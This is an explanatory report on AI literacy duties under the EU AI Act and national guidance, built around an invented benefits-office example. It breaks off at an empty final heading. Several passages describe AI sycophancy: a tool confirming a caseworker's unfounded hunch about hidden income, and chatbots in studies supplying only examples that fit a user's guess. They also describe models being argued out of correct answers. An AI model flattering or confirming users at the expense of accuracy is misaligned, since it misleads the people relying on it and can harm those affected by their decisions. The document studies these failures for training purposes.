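# What AI literacy obligations require organizations to teach about model failure modes

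## AI literacy, model failure modes and automation bias

AI literacy is the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make informed use of artificial intelligence and recognise its risks. Laws and government guidance increasingly require or advise organizations to build it among their staff. The broadest duty is in the EU, where the AI Act has required companies and public bodies since February 2025 to address the AI literacy of the people who operate AI for them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* softened the wording of this duty in July 2026, partly to reduce the burden on smaller firms. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, know of no other jurisdiction with a duty that covers the whole economy.

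A course on AI can teach how to write a good prompt, which data to keep out of a chatbot, or what a neural network is, but whether it makes anyone safer depends largely on what it teaches about failure modes, the recurring and describable ways in which a model's output, or a person's use of it, goes wrong. Velasco and colleagues argue that most corporate training aims at productivity instead, so an employee can become fluent in prompting and still not notice when a model's output is misleading. They found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what the EU duty requires.

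The number of people who might need such training keeps growing. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Velasco and colleagues cite a European Commission survey in which nearly a quarter of European workers used AI for work tasks.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional purpose. The article's definition of AI literacy covers providers, deployers and the "affected persons", meaning people affected by a system's output, but the training duty covers only staff and others who work with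 AI on the organization's behalf.

### A benefits office

In an invented example, caseworkers in a benefits office decide claims for income support. Each claim comes with an application form, payslips, bank statements and perhaps a letter from a landlord or doctor. The office has bought a tool that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text. When a caseworker opens a file, the tool produces a one-page summary and recommends granting the claim, refusing it or asking for more papers. The caseworker can ask the tool further questions in a chat window, and then signs the decision. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The Act lists public benefits as a high-risk use, so stricter rules apply to this tool than to a chatbot that drafts the office newsletter.

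The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that the state's employment agency prepared to have a Google-run tool read the documents from an appeal hearing, check them against Nevada law and produce a ruling in about five minutes. The referee, a state employee who hears the appeal, must sign off on the ruling. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong law and missed some of the documents, but the agency's director said these problems no longer occurred. The contract requires that state workers judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten. If the tool only just met this standard, a referee would see one wrong ruling in ten, usually after several correct ones.

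The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Specialists judged 9% of its summaries inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, and removed them before the pilot began. Of the users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. The pilot could not show whether decision-makers would have caught the bad summaries, because no decision-maker saw them.

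In all these offices the safeguard is human oversight, which means that a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts a person's involvement as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as effectively automated, no matter who signs it.

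### Failures of the model and failures of the person

Suppose a claimant's bank statement shows a single deposit of €900, and a letter later in the file explains that it was a loan from her brother.

Hallucination is model output that is false or invented but stated as fact. For example, a model's summary of a case file might mention a second job that appears nowhere in the file. A caseworker can catch this by looking for a payslip from that job and finding none.

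Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to its user at the expense of accuracy. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, describe the central case as overly affirming what the user already believes or prefers. For example, the tool reports the €900 as a loan when the caseworker asks about it neutrally, but if the caseworker says it looks like undeclared income, the tool finds reasons to agree, even though the file is the same. The effect is common. When Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, had users state a preference before asking about it, agreement rose in 105 of 106 models, by 24 percentage points on average.

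Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. It is a failure of the person, whereas hallucination and sycophancy are failures of the model. The caseworker shows this bias if the tool recommends refusal and they sign without reaching the brother's letter, or read it and sign anyway. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine did not alert them. Signing the wrongful refusal is an error of commission. If the tool does not mention that a medical certificate has expired, and the caseworker therefore never checks the date, that is an error of omission, which is harder to train against because nothing on the screen is false.

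Automation bias can occur with ordinary software as well as AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because its managers trusted a faulty accounting system, even though it was implausible that so many of them were thieves. The bias is not always strong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court files with AI help tended to follow the AI's wrong recommendations, but the differences from unaided reviewers were small.

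Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Automation bias is one cause, but a caseworker rushing to close forty files may also over-rely on a tool they barely trust. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, uses the term "aversion bias" for the opposite error of rejecting a system's suggestions on principle. Training that only frightens people could replace over-reliance with aversion bias, leading caseworkers to reject correct recommendations along with wrong ones.

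The distinction between model failures and human failures matters because they have different remedies. A provider can reduce hallucination or sycophancy by changing the model, and can warn deployers about what remains. Automation bias depends on the user, the interface and the workplace. A more accurate model may even make it worse, because people who see an error only once in a thousand files get little practice in spotting errors.

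### How sycophancy and automation bias compound

Sycophancy and automation bias do more damage together than separately. Suppose a caseworker mentions a hunch about hidden income to an AI tool, and the tool sycophantically confirms it. The caseworker now has what looks like a second opinion and, because of automation bias, sees less reason to finish reading the file, which would have shown that the confirmation was false.

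Some invented numbers show the size of the mistake. Suppose the caseworker is 60% sure that the income was hidden and treats the tool as an independent reader that answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. When the tool agrees, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises 60% to 93%: 0.6 × 0.9 divided by (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). But if the tool agreed with every hint, whether or not the claimant had hidden anything, its agreement would carry no information and the caseworker should stay at 60%. If the tool confirms correct hints 95% of the time and wrong ones 70% of the time, its agreement justifies 67%. In that case, about 26 of the 33 points added in the first calculation come from wrongly assuming that the tool is independent.

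Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out a general version, in which the chatbot supplies examples instead of verdicts. A user sees some initial evidence d₀, holds beliefs p(h | d₀) about the possible hypotheses h, picks one of them, h*, and mentions it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and returns examples d₁, d₂ and so on from the true process. After n of these, the logarithm of the user's belief in any hypothesis is, up to a constant,

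log p(h | d₀) + Σ log p(dᵢ | h)

and as n grows the sum comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts what the world actually produces. The user closes in on the truth.

A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from p(d | h*) instead: the examples one would expect if the user were right. The user, unaware of this, updates exactly as before. Take the average over the hypotheses that users might pick and the examples they would then receive, and the result is

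E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

As a group, such users end the conversation no nearer the truth than they began, because the overall probability of receiving a given example, Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit h* and becomes steadily surer of it. Being mistaken about where the evidence came from is enough to cause this, even in a user who isn't lazy, vain or prejudiced.

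The researchers tested the prediction on 557 people with a variant of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them a new triple. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot ignored the guess and took its triples from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When the chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess, 8.4% found the rule, about the same as with the unmodified model. The puzzle was abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a benefits office. The cause is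 also unclear. The model may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, which would be closer to following instructions than to flattery.

The chatbot misled people without showing them anything false, since every triple obeyed the rule, and that does carry over. A summary of the claimant's file could contain only accurate sentences, all pointing towards hidden income, and leave out the brother's letter. A caseworker whose training covered only hallucination would check each sentence and find nothing wrong. Training would help more if it taught caseworkers that the hint shapes the answer, so that they would ask a neutral question first or look for what the summary omits.

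Experts can correct a model in conversation, but they can also talk it out of a correct answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studied exchanges in which clinicians defend their own diagnostic reasoning to a model, including cases where the model was initially right and the clinician was wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic answers raised people's trust in the model, which is unlikely to encourage them to check its next answer.

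### Knowing, recognising and acting

Knowing about a failure mode, recognising it and acting on it are separate steps, and someone can manage one and still fail at the next. A caseworker can know that language models invent facts, and say so in a quiz, but not notice that a particular summary mentions a job the claimant never had. Acting on the error means reopening the file, overriding the recommendation and perhaps reporting the fault.

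Kahn and colleagues illustrate the first gap with an example from Tesla. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then the company's president and presumably one of the people best informed about its Autopilot, tried the system and wrote in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that this was "not a recommended use".

Professional skill does not reliably prevent automation bias either. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience. Working with AI may also erode the skill itself. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions a study of clinicians whose tumour detection rate in colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with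 AI.

Whether staff act on an error they recognise depends partly on their employer. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a category. According to the EDPS, however, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare payments and sent out debt notices, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

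The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the system must offer a way to intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, the power to override, and intentions that fit the role. Training can supply some of the information and may influence the intentions, but it cannot add an override button or lower a quota. Training can therefore fully satisfy a literacy duty without changing the benefits office's error rate.

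### Three questions for any rule

Legal texts on AI literacy training vary so much in form that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions: whom each text binds and how firmly, which failure it names, and what proof of learning it requires.

Who bears the duty matters to the claimant. The software company can write a warning into the manual, while the office can decide who attends a course and how many files they close in a day. It also matters whether the text is a law with penalties, an instruction to government agencies or advice that an employer may ignore.

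The second question is included because an office could meet a general duty to teach "risks" or "limitations" with an hour on data protection. In EU law, the European Commission's edition of *Article 14*, on human oversight of high-risk systems, names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A text that names one failure may still leave out others, and a caseworker who has learned to distrust the system in general may not realize that it is agreeing with her.

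An attendance list shows that the caseworkers attended a course, and a quiz shows what they know. To find out whether they recognise a failure, the office would have to run a seeded-error test, mixing summaries with known errors in among the ordinary ones and counting how many its staff catch. Only the record of real decisions shows whether they act on what they recognise, through the recommendations they overrode and those they should have overridden.

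## The EU's general AI literacy duty

The first paragraph of Article 4 of the AI Act sets out organizations' entire general literacy duty. As amended in July 2026, it requires providers and deployers to adopt measures that "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems for them. In choosing these measures, providers and deployers must consider what those people already know, the context in which they will use the system and the people on whom they will use it. They do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

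### Who owes the duty, and for whom

Nearly every organization that uses AI at work owes this duty. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecoms and energy networks, the duty applies regardless of size or sector, and using a chatbot is enough to trigger it. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A that the National Law Review dates to 7 May 2025, extends the duty to companies and public bodies outside the EU if their systems are on the EU market or their use of AI affects people in the EU. The benefits office owes the duty for both the tool that recommends decisions and the chatbot that drafts the newsletter.

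The duty covers people who deal directly with an AI system. Besides employees, the Commission includes people "broadly under the organisational remit", such as contractors, service providers and clients. The office must therefore train an agency worker who fills in for a sick caseworker. It does not have to train the claimant, but it uses the tool on her, so the caseworkers' training has to take her position into account.

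Article 4 comes closest to addressing failure modes in the factors it requires an organization to weigh. A caseworker with twenty years in the job can spot a forged payslip but may know nothing about language models, while an engineer at the software company probably understands the models but not the casework. The context of use includes a chat window where caseworkers type their suspicions, and sycophancy can cause harm there. One wrong refusal may cause a claimant on income support to miss a month's rent. An office that considered all these factors would end up teaching about sycophancy and automation bias, even though Article 4 mentions neither. An off-the-shelf webinar on the history of machine learning would ignore them, which on a plain reading would be an authority's best ground for objecting to it.

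The definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56), which the amendment did not change, sets the subject matter. It includes awareness of "the opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm it can cause". Hallucination is plainly such a risk. Automation bias fits less easily because it concerns how people behave when they use AI, and training on the risks of AI could omit that. A list of technical defects could easily omit sycophancy too, since the user's own words trigger it.

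### From "ensure" to "support"

The 2024 wording, which applied from 2 February 2025, required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) says the Act "gives little away" about what compliance would look like. Still, "sufficient level" named a result, and "to their best extent" limited how hard an organization had to try to reach it. An office that had done its best could comply even if its caseworkers stayed ignorant, but an authority could still ask whether they knew enough to question the particular tool they used.

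The new wording doesn't specify a result that the measures must achieve. An authority can ask whether the office took any measures, whether they could plausibly develop anyone's literacy, and whether the office weighed the required factors. If four in ten caseworkers still didn't know after a course that the tool can invent facts, that would at most suggest that the course was poor. The old text would have made it evidence of a breach unless the office could show it had done what it could.

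The sentence about individuals removes only the need to guarantee a specific level of AI literacy for each person. An employer may still set a pass mark, and an authority could arguably still consider how a whole team performs when judging whether the measures support AI literacy. It is unclear how authorities will read the sentence.

The old text was weaker in practice than its wording suggested. It required organizations to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, but the Commission said in its Q&A, written while that text applied, that they did not have to measure what their employees knew. Few organizations could have proved that they complied with the standard the amendment removed, and few authorities could have proved a violation. The amendment matters mainly because authorities and courts could have given "sufficient" a concrete meaning case by case, as courts have done with words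 like "reasonable". A decision about a benefits office, for example, might eventually have specified that its staff must know about automation bias.

### How the wording changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The proposal would have weakened the literacy duty more than the final law did, leaving employers with no obligation under Article 4. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the texts, shows the old duty beside the proposed wording, under which the Commission and the member states "shall encourage" providers and deployers to take literacy measures.

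The Commission argued that smaller companies might struggle to carry out the duty and called AI literacy a "strategic priority", according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series*. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* reports that the Commission also wanted to avoid overlap with the separate rules on the competence of people who operate high-risk systems. The Commission estimated that the whole package could save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from the change to the literacy duty, compared with €68 million to €204 million from postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical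 in nature".

On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, to adopt amendments that restored a duty on employers, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, wrote in its summary of the committee version that providers and deployers would have to take measures "to support the improvement" of their staff's AI literacy, and that the Commission would have to issue guidance on how to do so. Parliament also wanted the Commission and the member states to support AI literacy among the general public.

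Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in early May. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the member states' representatives confirmed it on 13 May. The compromise added that organizations need not guarantee a specific level of AI literacy for each individual. Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, 174 members abstained, far more than in March. The package also banned "nudification" apps and postponed the high-risk rules, so the abstentions are weak evidence of members' views on training. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the new Article 4 took effect on 27 July 2026.

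| Text | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of literacy |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy |
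| Law in force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Take measures to support the development of literacy, without guaranteeing any individual's level |

Parliament did not get every detail it wanted. The Commission must now publish "practical examples" of compliance instead of the guidance proposed in the committee text, and public support under Article 4 covers only the efforts of providers and deployers.

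### The dispute over flexibility

Lawmakers wrote in recital 8 of the amending regulation that strict duties to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that data showed an extra compliance burden, especially for smaller enterprises. A translation agency with two employees, for example, would have had to work out what "sufficient" meant without a legal department. Under the old wording, the Commission's AI Office, which coordinates the application of the Act, had already said it would not impose strict requirements because AI literacy is a broad subject and the technology changes fast. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, supported the proposed change. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus, a German platform that offers AI courses, welcomed the final version as a pragmatic recalibration.

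Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any literacy programme achieves what the old duty required, which is also an argument against that duty. If nobody knows which training produces a sufficient level of literacy, organizations will struggle to comply in good faith and will buy whatever looks most like compliance. But the same lack of evidence can also support keeping the old duty, because a law that requires only courses is unlikely to reveal which ones work.

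In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the Commission's proposal. They recommended keeping the duty on providers and deployers, and said that any new task for the Commission or the member states should complement the responsibilities of those who develop and use AI (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, their reason was that literacy helps people protect fundamental rights and supports compliance with the rest of the Act. The final law mostly follows their advice, since employers and public authorities now both have a task. Niestadt reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the obligation to ensure a "sufficient level", but the final law dropped those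 words. The consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the reversal of the duty.

The estimated saving of €222.75 million was for a proposal that would have abolished the employer's duty, so the milder amendment presumably saves less. The estimate also counts administrative costs but leaves out any harm that poorly trained staff cause to the people they make decisions about. A company can save money on a training duty by keeping fewer records or by running fewer courses. Lawmakers wrote in recital 8 that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". Companies that took this seriously would keep the courses and save only on paperwork. If much of the saving came from cancelled courses, the firms that most needed the duty would not be giving literacy that priority.

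Niestadt also notes that in a Commission consultation, small and medium-sized companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Their answers were about digital rules in general, so they are only indirect evidence about Article 4. Still, they suggest that the burden came partly from not knowing what to do, which a vaguer duty does not fix.

Both camps were arguing about how firmly the law should bind employers, which is a separate question from what employees should learn. The law could have given employers flexibility and still specified what to teach. If Article 4 had included a short list of failure modes, the translation agency could have covered it in perhaps a quarter of an hour per employee, with no certificate, level or test. EU lawmakers named automation bias in the rules on overseeing high-risk systems, but they left the content of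 the general duty to guidance.

### What the guidance asks organizations to teach

The European Commission's Q&A lists four minimum considerations for organizations. An organization should give its people a general understanding of AI, including how it works, which systems the organization uses, and the opportunities and dangers of those systems. It should consider whether it is a provider or a deployer. It should consider the risks of its particular systems, what employees need to know about those risks, and whether that includes how to mitigate them. It should then build its programme on that analysis, adjusted to the staff's existing knowledge and to the system's sector and purpose.

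In the benefits office, training on the Commission's first two points would take a morning and could be the same anywhere in Europe. It would cover what a language model is, what a deployer is, and which tools the office has bought. Failure modes first come up under the third point, where the Commission asks questions and leaves the office to answer them. An office that answered "the summary may contain invented facts, so check names and amounts" would have considered a risk and a mitigation, but its caseworkers would still not know that a hint in the chat window can change the tool's answer.

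Hallucination is the only failure mode that the Commission names in its answers on content. Asked whether the duty applies to a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, it replied that they "should be informed about the specific risks, for example hallucination". The example is reasonable for a copywriter. The most relevant answer for a caseworker who signs decisions is about companies that keep a "human-in-the-loop", a person who checks or approves what the AI does. The Commission says such a person needs "the appropriate skills, targeted as to the system they are using". Those skills could well include resisting automation bias, but the answer does not mention it.

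Some of the Commission's other answers are firmer than the text of Article 4. The Commission warns that in many cases, giving staff the instructions for use and asking them to read them "might be ineffective and insufficient". For high-risk systems, it says that relying on the instructions is not enough, because deployers have a separate duty to train the people who handle those systems.

The Commission is more relaxed about experts. It would normally regard people with a degree or experience in AI development as literate without further action, although this depends on the tool and their qualification, and the organization should still ask whether they know all the risks. The assumption that expertise is enough seems doubtful for automation bias, as Tesla's president suggested when he reported missing exits while using Autopilot.

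The Commission's programme for its own employees has a similar gap. Its learning packages for generalists, managers and developers sort people by technical role. A caseworker who approves AI recommendations all day would count as a generalist, as would a colleague who uses AI to tidy up emails, though the caseworker has far more opportunity to harm someone by agreeing with the AI too quickly.

The Commission does not require a certificate or an AI officer as proof of compliance. An organization "can keep an internal record of trainings and/or other guiding initiatives". These answers fit the amended Article 4 at least as well as the old one, but the Q&A still explains the old duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and there is no sign of a version updated for the July 2026 amendment. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, hosts a copy of the same pre-amendment text.

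The Bundesnetzagentur has updated its guidance and quotes the new Article 4 in full. It recommends building literacy in stages:

- Stage 1 gives everyone the basics of data and AI, including terms and history, an overview of technologies such as large language models, and general opportunities and risks, for example through use cases or role play.
- Stage 2 covers the organization's role, the technical side of the AI it uses, and the specific opportunities, risks and legal classification of that AI.
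- Stage 3 is training for particular roles, with a technical, legal or ethical focus.

The Bundesnetzagentur calls this summary neither binding nor exhaustive. The summary does not mention automation bias, sycophancy or hallucination, but it leaves room to teach all three. For example, a role play in which one trainee pushes a chatbot towards a wrong conclusion would fit well in stage 1, and the regulator wants the content to cover "interaction with AI" as well as the technology. But a training provider could also follow all three stages and produce a course on technology and law that never addresses the trainees' own judgment.

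The German guidance is better on what organizations should do after the training. It advises them to record the type, content and duration of their measures and who took part, to evaluate regularly whether the measures met their objectives, and to offer refresher training when systems or uses change. To follow the advice on evaluation seriously, an office would need to find out what its caseworkers can do. The Bundesnetzagentur leaves the method to the organization, so a satisfaction survey might count as an evaluation.

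In the Netherlands, the data protection authority issued *Getting started with AI literacy* in March 2025 and a second guide, *Building further on AI literacy*, that October. A timeline from SAIG (2026), a website that tracks the AI Act's legal status, lists the second guide's four steps as identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate. These are sensible steps for managing a training programme on any subject, so whether a Dutch caseworker is taught about automation bias or sycophancy depends on the objectives her employer sets in the second step.

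### Enforcement since August 2026

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, public bodies that check whether products on its market comply with EU law. These authorities, not the Commission's AI Office, supervise Article 4. The Commission's Q&A gives the start of supervision as 2 August 2026 in one answer and 3 August in another. The duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy had applied for almost eighteen months when the new wording replaced it, about a week before supervision was due to begin. When organizations asked whether authorities might later penalise failures from that period, the Commission promised only a "coherent application of the rules".

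Penalties come from national law. Member states were supposed to adopt the necessary laws by 2 August 2025, but Niestadt lists the appointment of national authorities among several preparations for the Act that ran late. According to SAIG, the Dutch government's consultation on the bill that names the supervisors and sets the sanctions ran from 20 April to 1 June 2026, ending ten months after the deadline and two months before supervision was due to start. A company with offices in several EU countries may thus face different penalties for breaching the same duty, or for a while none.

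Any sanction must be proportionate. The Commission expects authorities to consider how serious an infringement was and whether it was intentional or negligent, and says a penalty may be more likely where there is proof that a lack of appropriate training or guidance caused an incident. This makes some sense for hallucination, which can produce an obvious incident, such as a letter to a claimant about a job she never had. Automation bias leaves less evidence. When a caseworker signs a wrong refusal because the tool recommended it, the file shows a recommendation and a signed decision that agree. If the claimant does not appeal, nobody may ever classify the refusal as an incident or connect it with training.

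The Commission also describes private enforcement, in which a person sues over harm they believe an organization's breach of Article 4 caused. It adds that the AI Act itself creates no right to compensation, so the claim has to rest on national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and therefore recommends keeping good records.

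The claimant whose loan was treated as "hidden income" would have difficulty proving causation. She would probably have to persuade a court that a properly trained caseworker would have read her brother's letter and overruled the tool. A record showing that caseworkers had practised on files with planted errors would support the office. A record of a one-hour session on data protection would show that the office did something under Article 4, but it could help the claimant by showing that the session taught nothing relevant to the mistake.

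The amended article also assigns tasks to public bodies but sets no deadlines for them. The Commission must publish its practical examples on the AI Act's single information platform. The platform has existed since October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025), but there was no sign of the examples by early December 2026. Organizations do have an older repository of more than 40 literacy programmes from companies and public bodies, which the Commission collected through surveys that ended in June 2025. The Commission checks the entries for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate or endorse them, and copying one creates no presumption of compliance.

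The AI Board, where the member states coordinate their application of the Act, must adopt recommendations that set out common objectives for literacy. These could name the failure modes that staff should know, which Article 4 does not do. The recommendations must take account of European competence frameworks. The two examples in recital 8 are a framework of digital skills for citizens and one on AI literacy for primary and secondary schools. Neither obviously covers workers such as caseworkers who routinely approve a machine's recommendations.

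At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, member states presented their work on AI literacy and on appointing market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention any adopted recommendations on literacy or any inspections or fines under Article 4. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

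## EU human oversight rules for high-risk systems

Article 14(4)(b) is the only clause of the AI Act that names automation bias, and it does not apply to any system before 2 December 2027. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to disclose the system's limitations, Article 14 requires the provider to deliver it in a form that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose and train those people. These three articles cover far fewer people than the general literacy duty in Article 4, which covers almost everyone who uses AI at work, but they are much more demanding.

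### From the manual to the overseer

The European Commission's edition of *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must include the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, a provider that knows its benefits tool misreads handwritten letters must disclose this in the instructions. The instructions must also describe circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The article gives no examples of such misuse, but a caseworker signing forty recommendations in an afternoon without opening the files would arguably qualify.

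Article 14 turns from the machine to the person. In the European Commission's edition, the provider must deliver the system so that its overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the following:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
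- intervene in its operation or stop it

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the benefits tool could hide its recommendation until the caseworker has opened every document. The office might cap the number of files per day or run a training exercise.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 26* then requires the office to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The article does not specify what the training should contain or mention automation bias.

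The manual could fill that gap. It must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions. If the software company's manual required every overseer to practise first on files with planted errors, the office would have to arrange this, although it could decide how to organise its staff and resources. One provider could determine what thousands of caseworkers learn about automation bias. But it has little commercial reason to require much training, since a rival tool with a less demanding manual would be cheaper to run.

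### What "enabled to remain aware" demands

The clause on automation bias places a duty on the provider for the overseer's benefit, but it does not require that any overseer actually be aware of the bias. The word "remain" suggests that one lesson in the first week is not enough. A caseworker who understood automation bias in January may have stopped thinking about it by June, after several hundred correct recommendations. The clause applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the benefits tool.

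A provider could try to comply with Article 14's clause on automation bias by adding a paragraph to the manual, showing on-screen reminders during work, or designing the system in a way that demonstrably helps people catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a simple duty to notify. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and that word would mean nothing if a provider never checked whether its warnings worked. They argue that the clause requires measures that make automation bias less likely.

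A court might not go that far. Lawmakers used "effectively" for oversight as a whole but "aware" for this particular bias, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets a provider argue that a warning was enough.

Article 14 sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, but not for benefits decisions. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. The rule works even if neither person has heard of automation bias, provided that the second does not simply copy the first.

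### The case against the clause

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, legal scholars at Oxford and Hagen, trace the focus on the provider to European product safety law, which regulates whoever puts a product on the market. Lawmakers discussed giving deployers more of the responsibility for oversight, but Article 14 does not reflect this. The legislative history also does not explain why automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law mentioned a cognitive bias.

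The clause dates from the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament gave a fuller account in an opinion, warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and calling for human oversight "based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias. The final recitals dropped this passage, including its explicit statement that training was part of the remedy.

The main complaint is that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias, which psychologists link to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, task complexity, the social environment and interface design. The software company designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the benefits office controls the workload and the training. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" training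 covers automation bias as far as the deployer can influence its causes. They consider this reading possible and plausible. If it is right, EU law will require the benefits office to teach its overseers about automation bias, though readers could not learn this from Article 26 alone.

Raising awareness of automation bias may also be the wrong goal. Psychologists mainly treat the bias as a problem of attention, and a caseworker who understands it well may still skim files late in a long day. Halving her caseload could reduce the bias without making her any more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act unnecessarily limits itself to raising awareness. They draw other methods from efforts against racial and gender bias in American courts, including reminders built into the work interface, slower decisions, simpler tasks and records that can reveal patterns of bias.

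The clause could even cause the opposite error, aversion bias. To be safe, a provider might design its tool to warn constantly that its output may be wrong, and overseers might start rejecting correct recommendations. These errors would harm both the office and the claimants whom the tool had rightly recommended for support. Researchers do not yet understand well how aversion bias interacts with automation bias.

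### How to prove a breach

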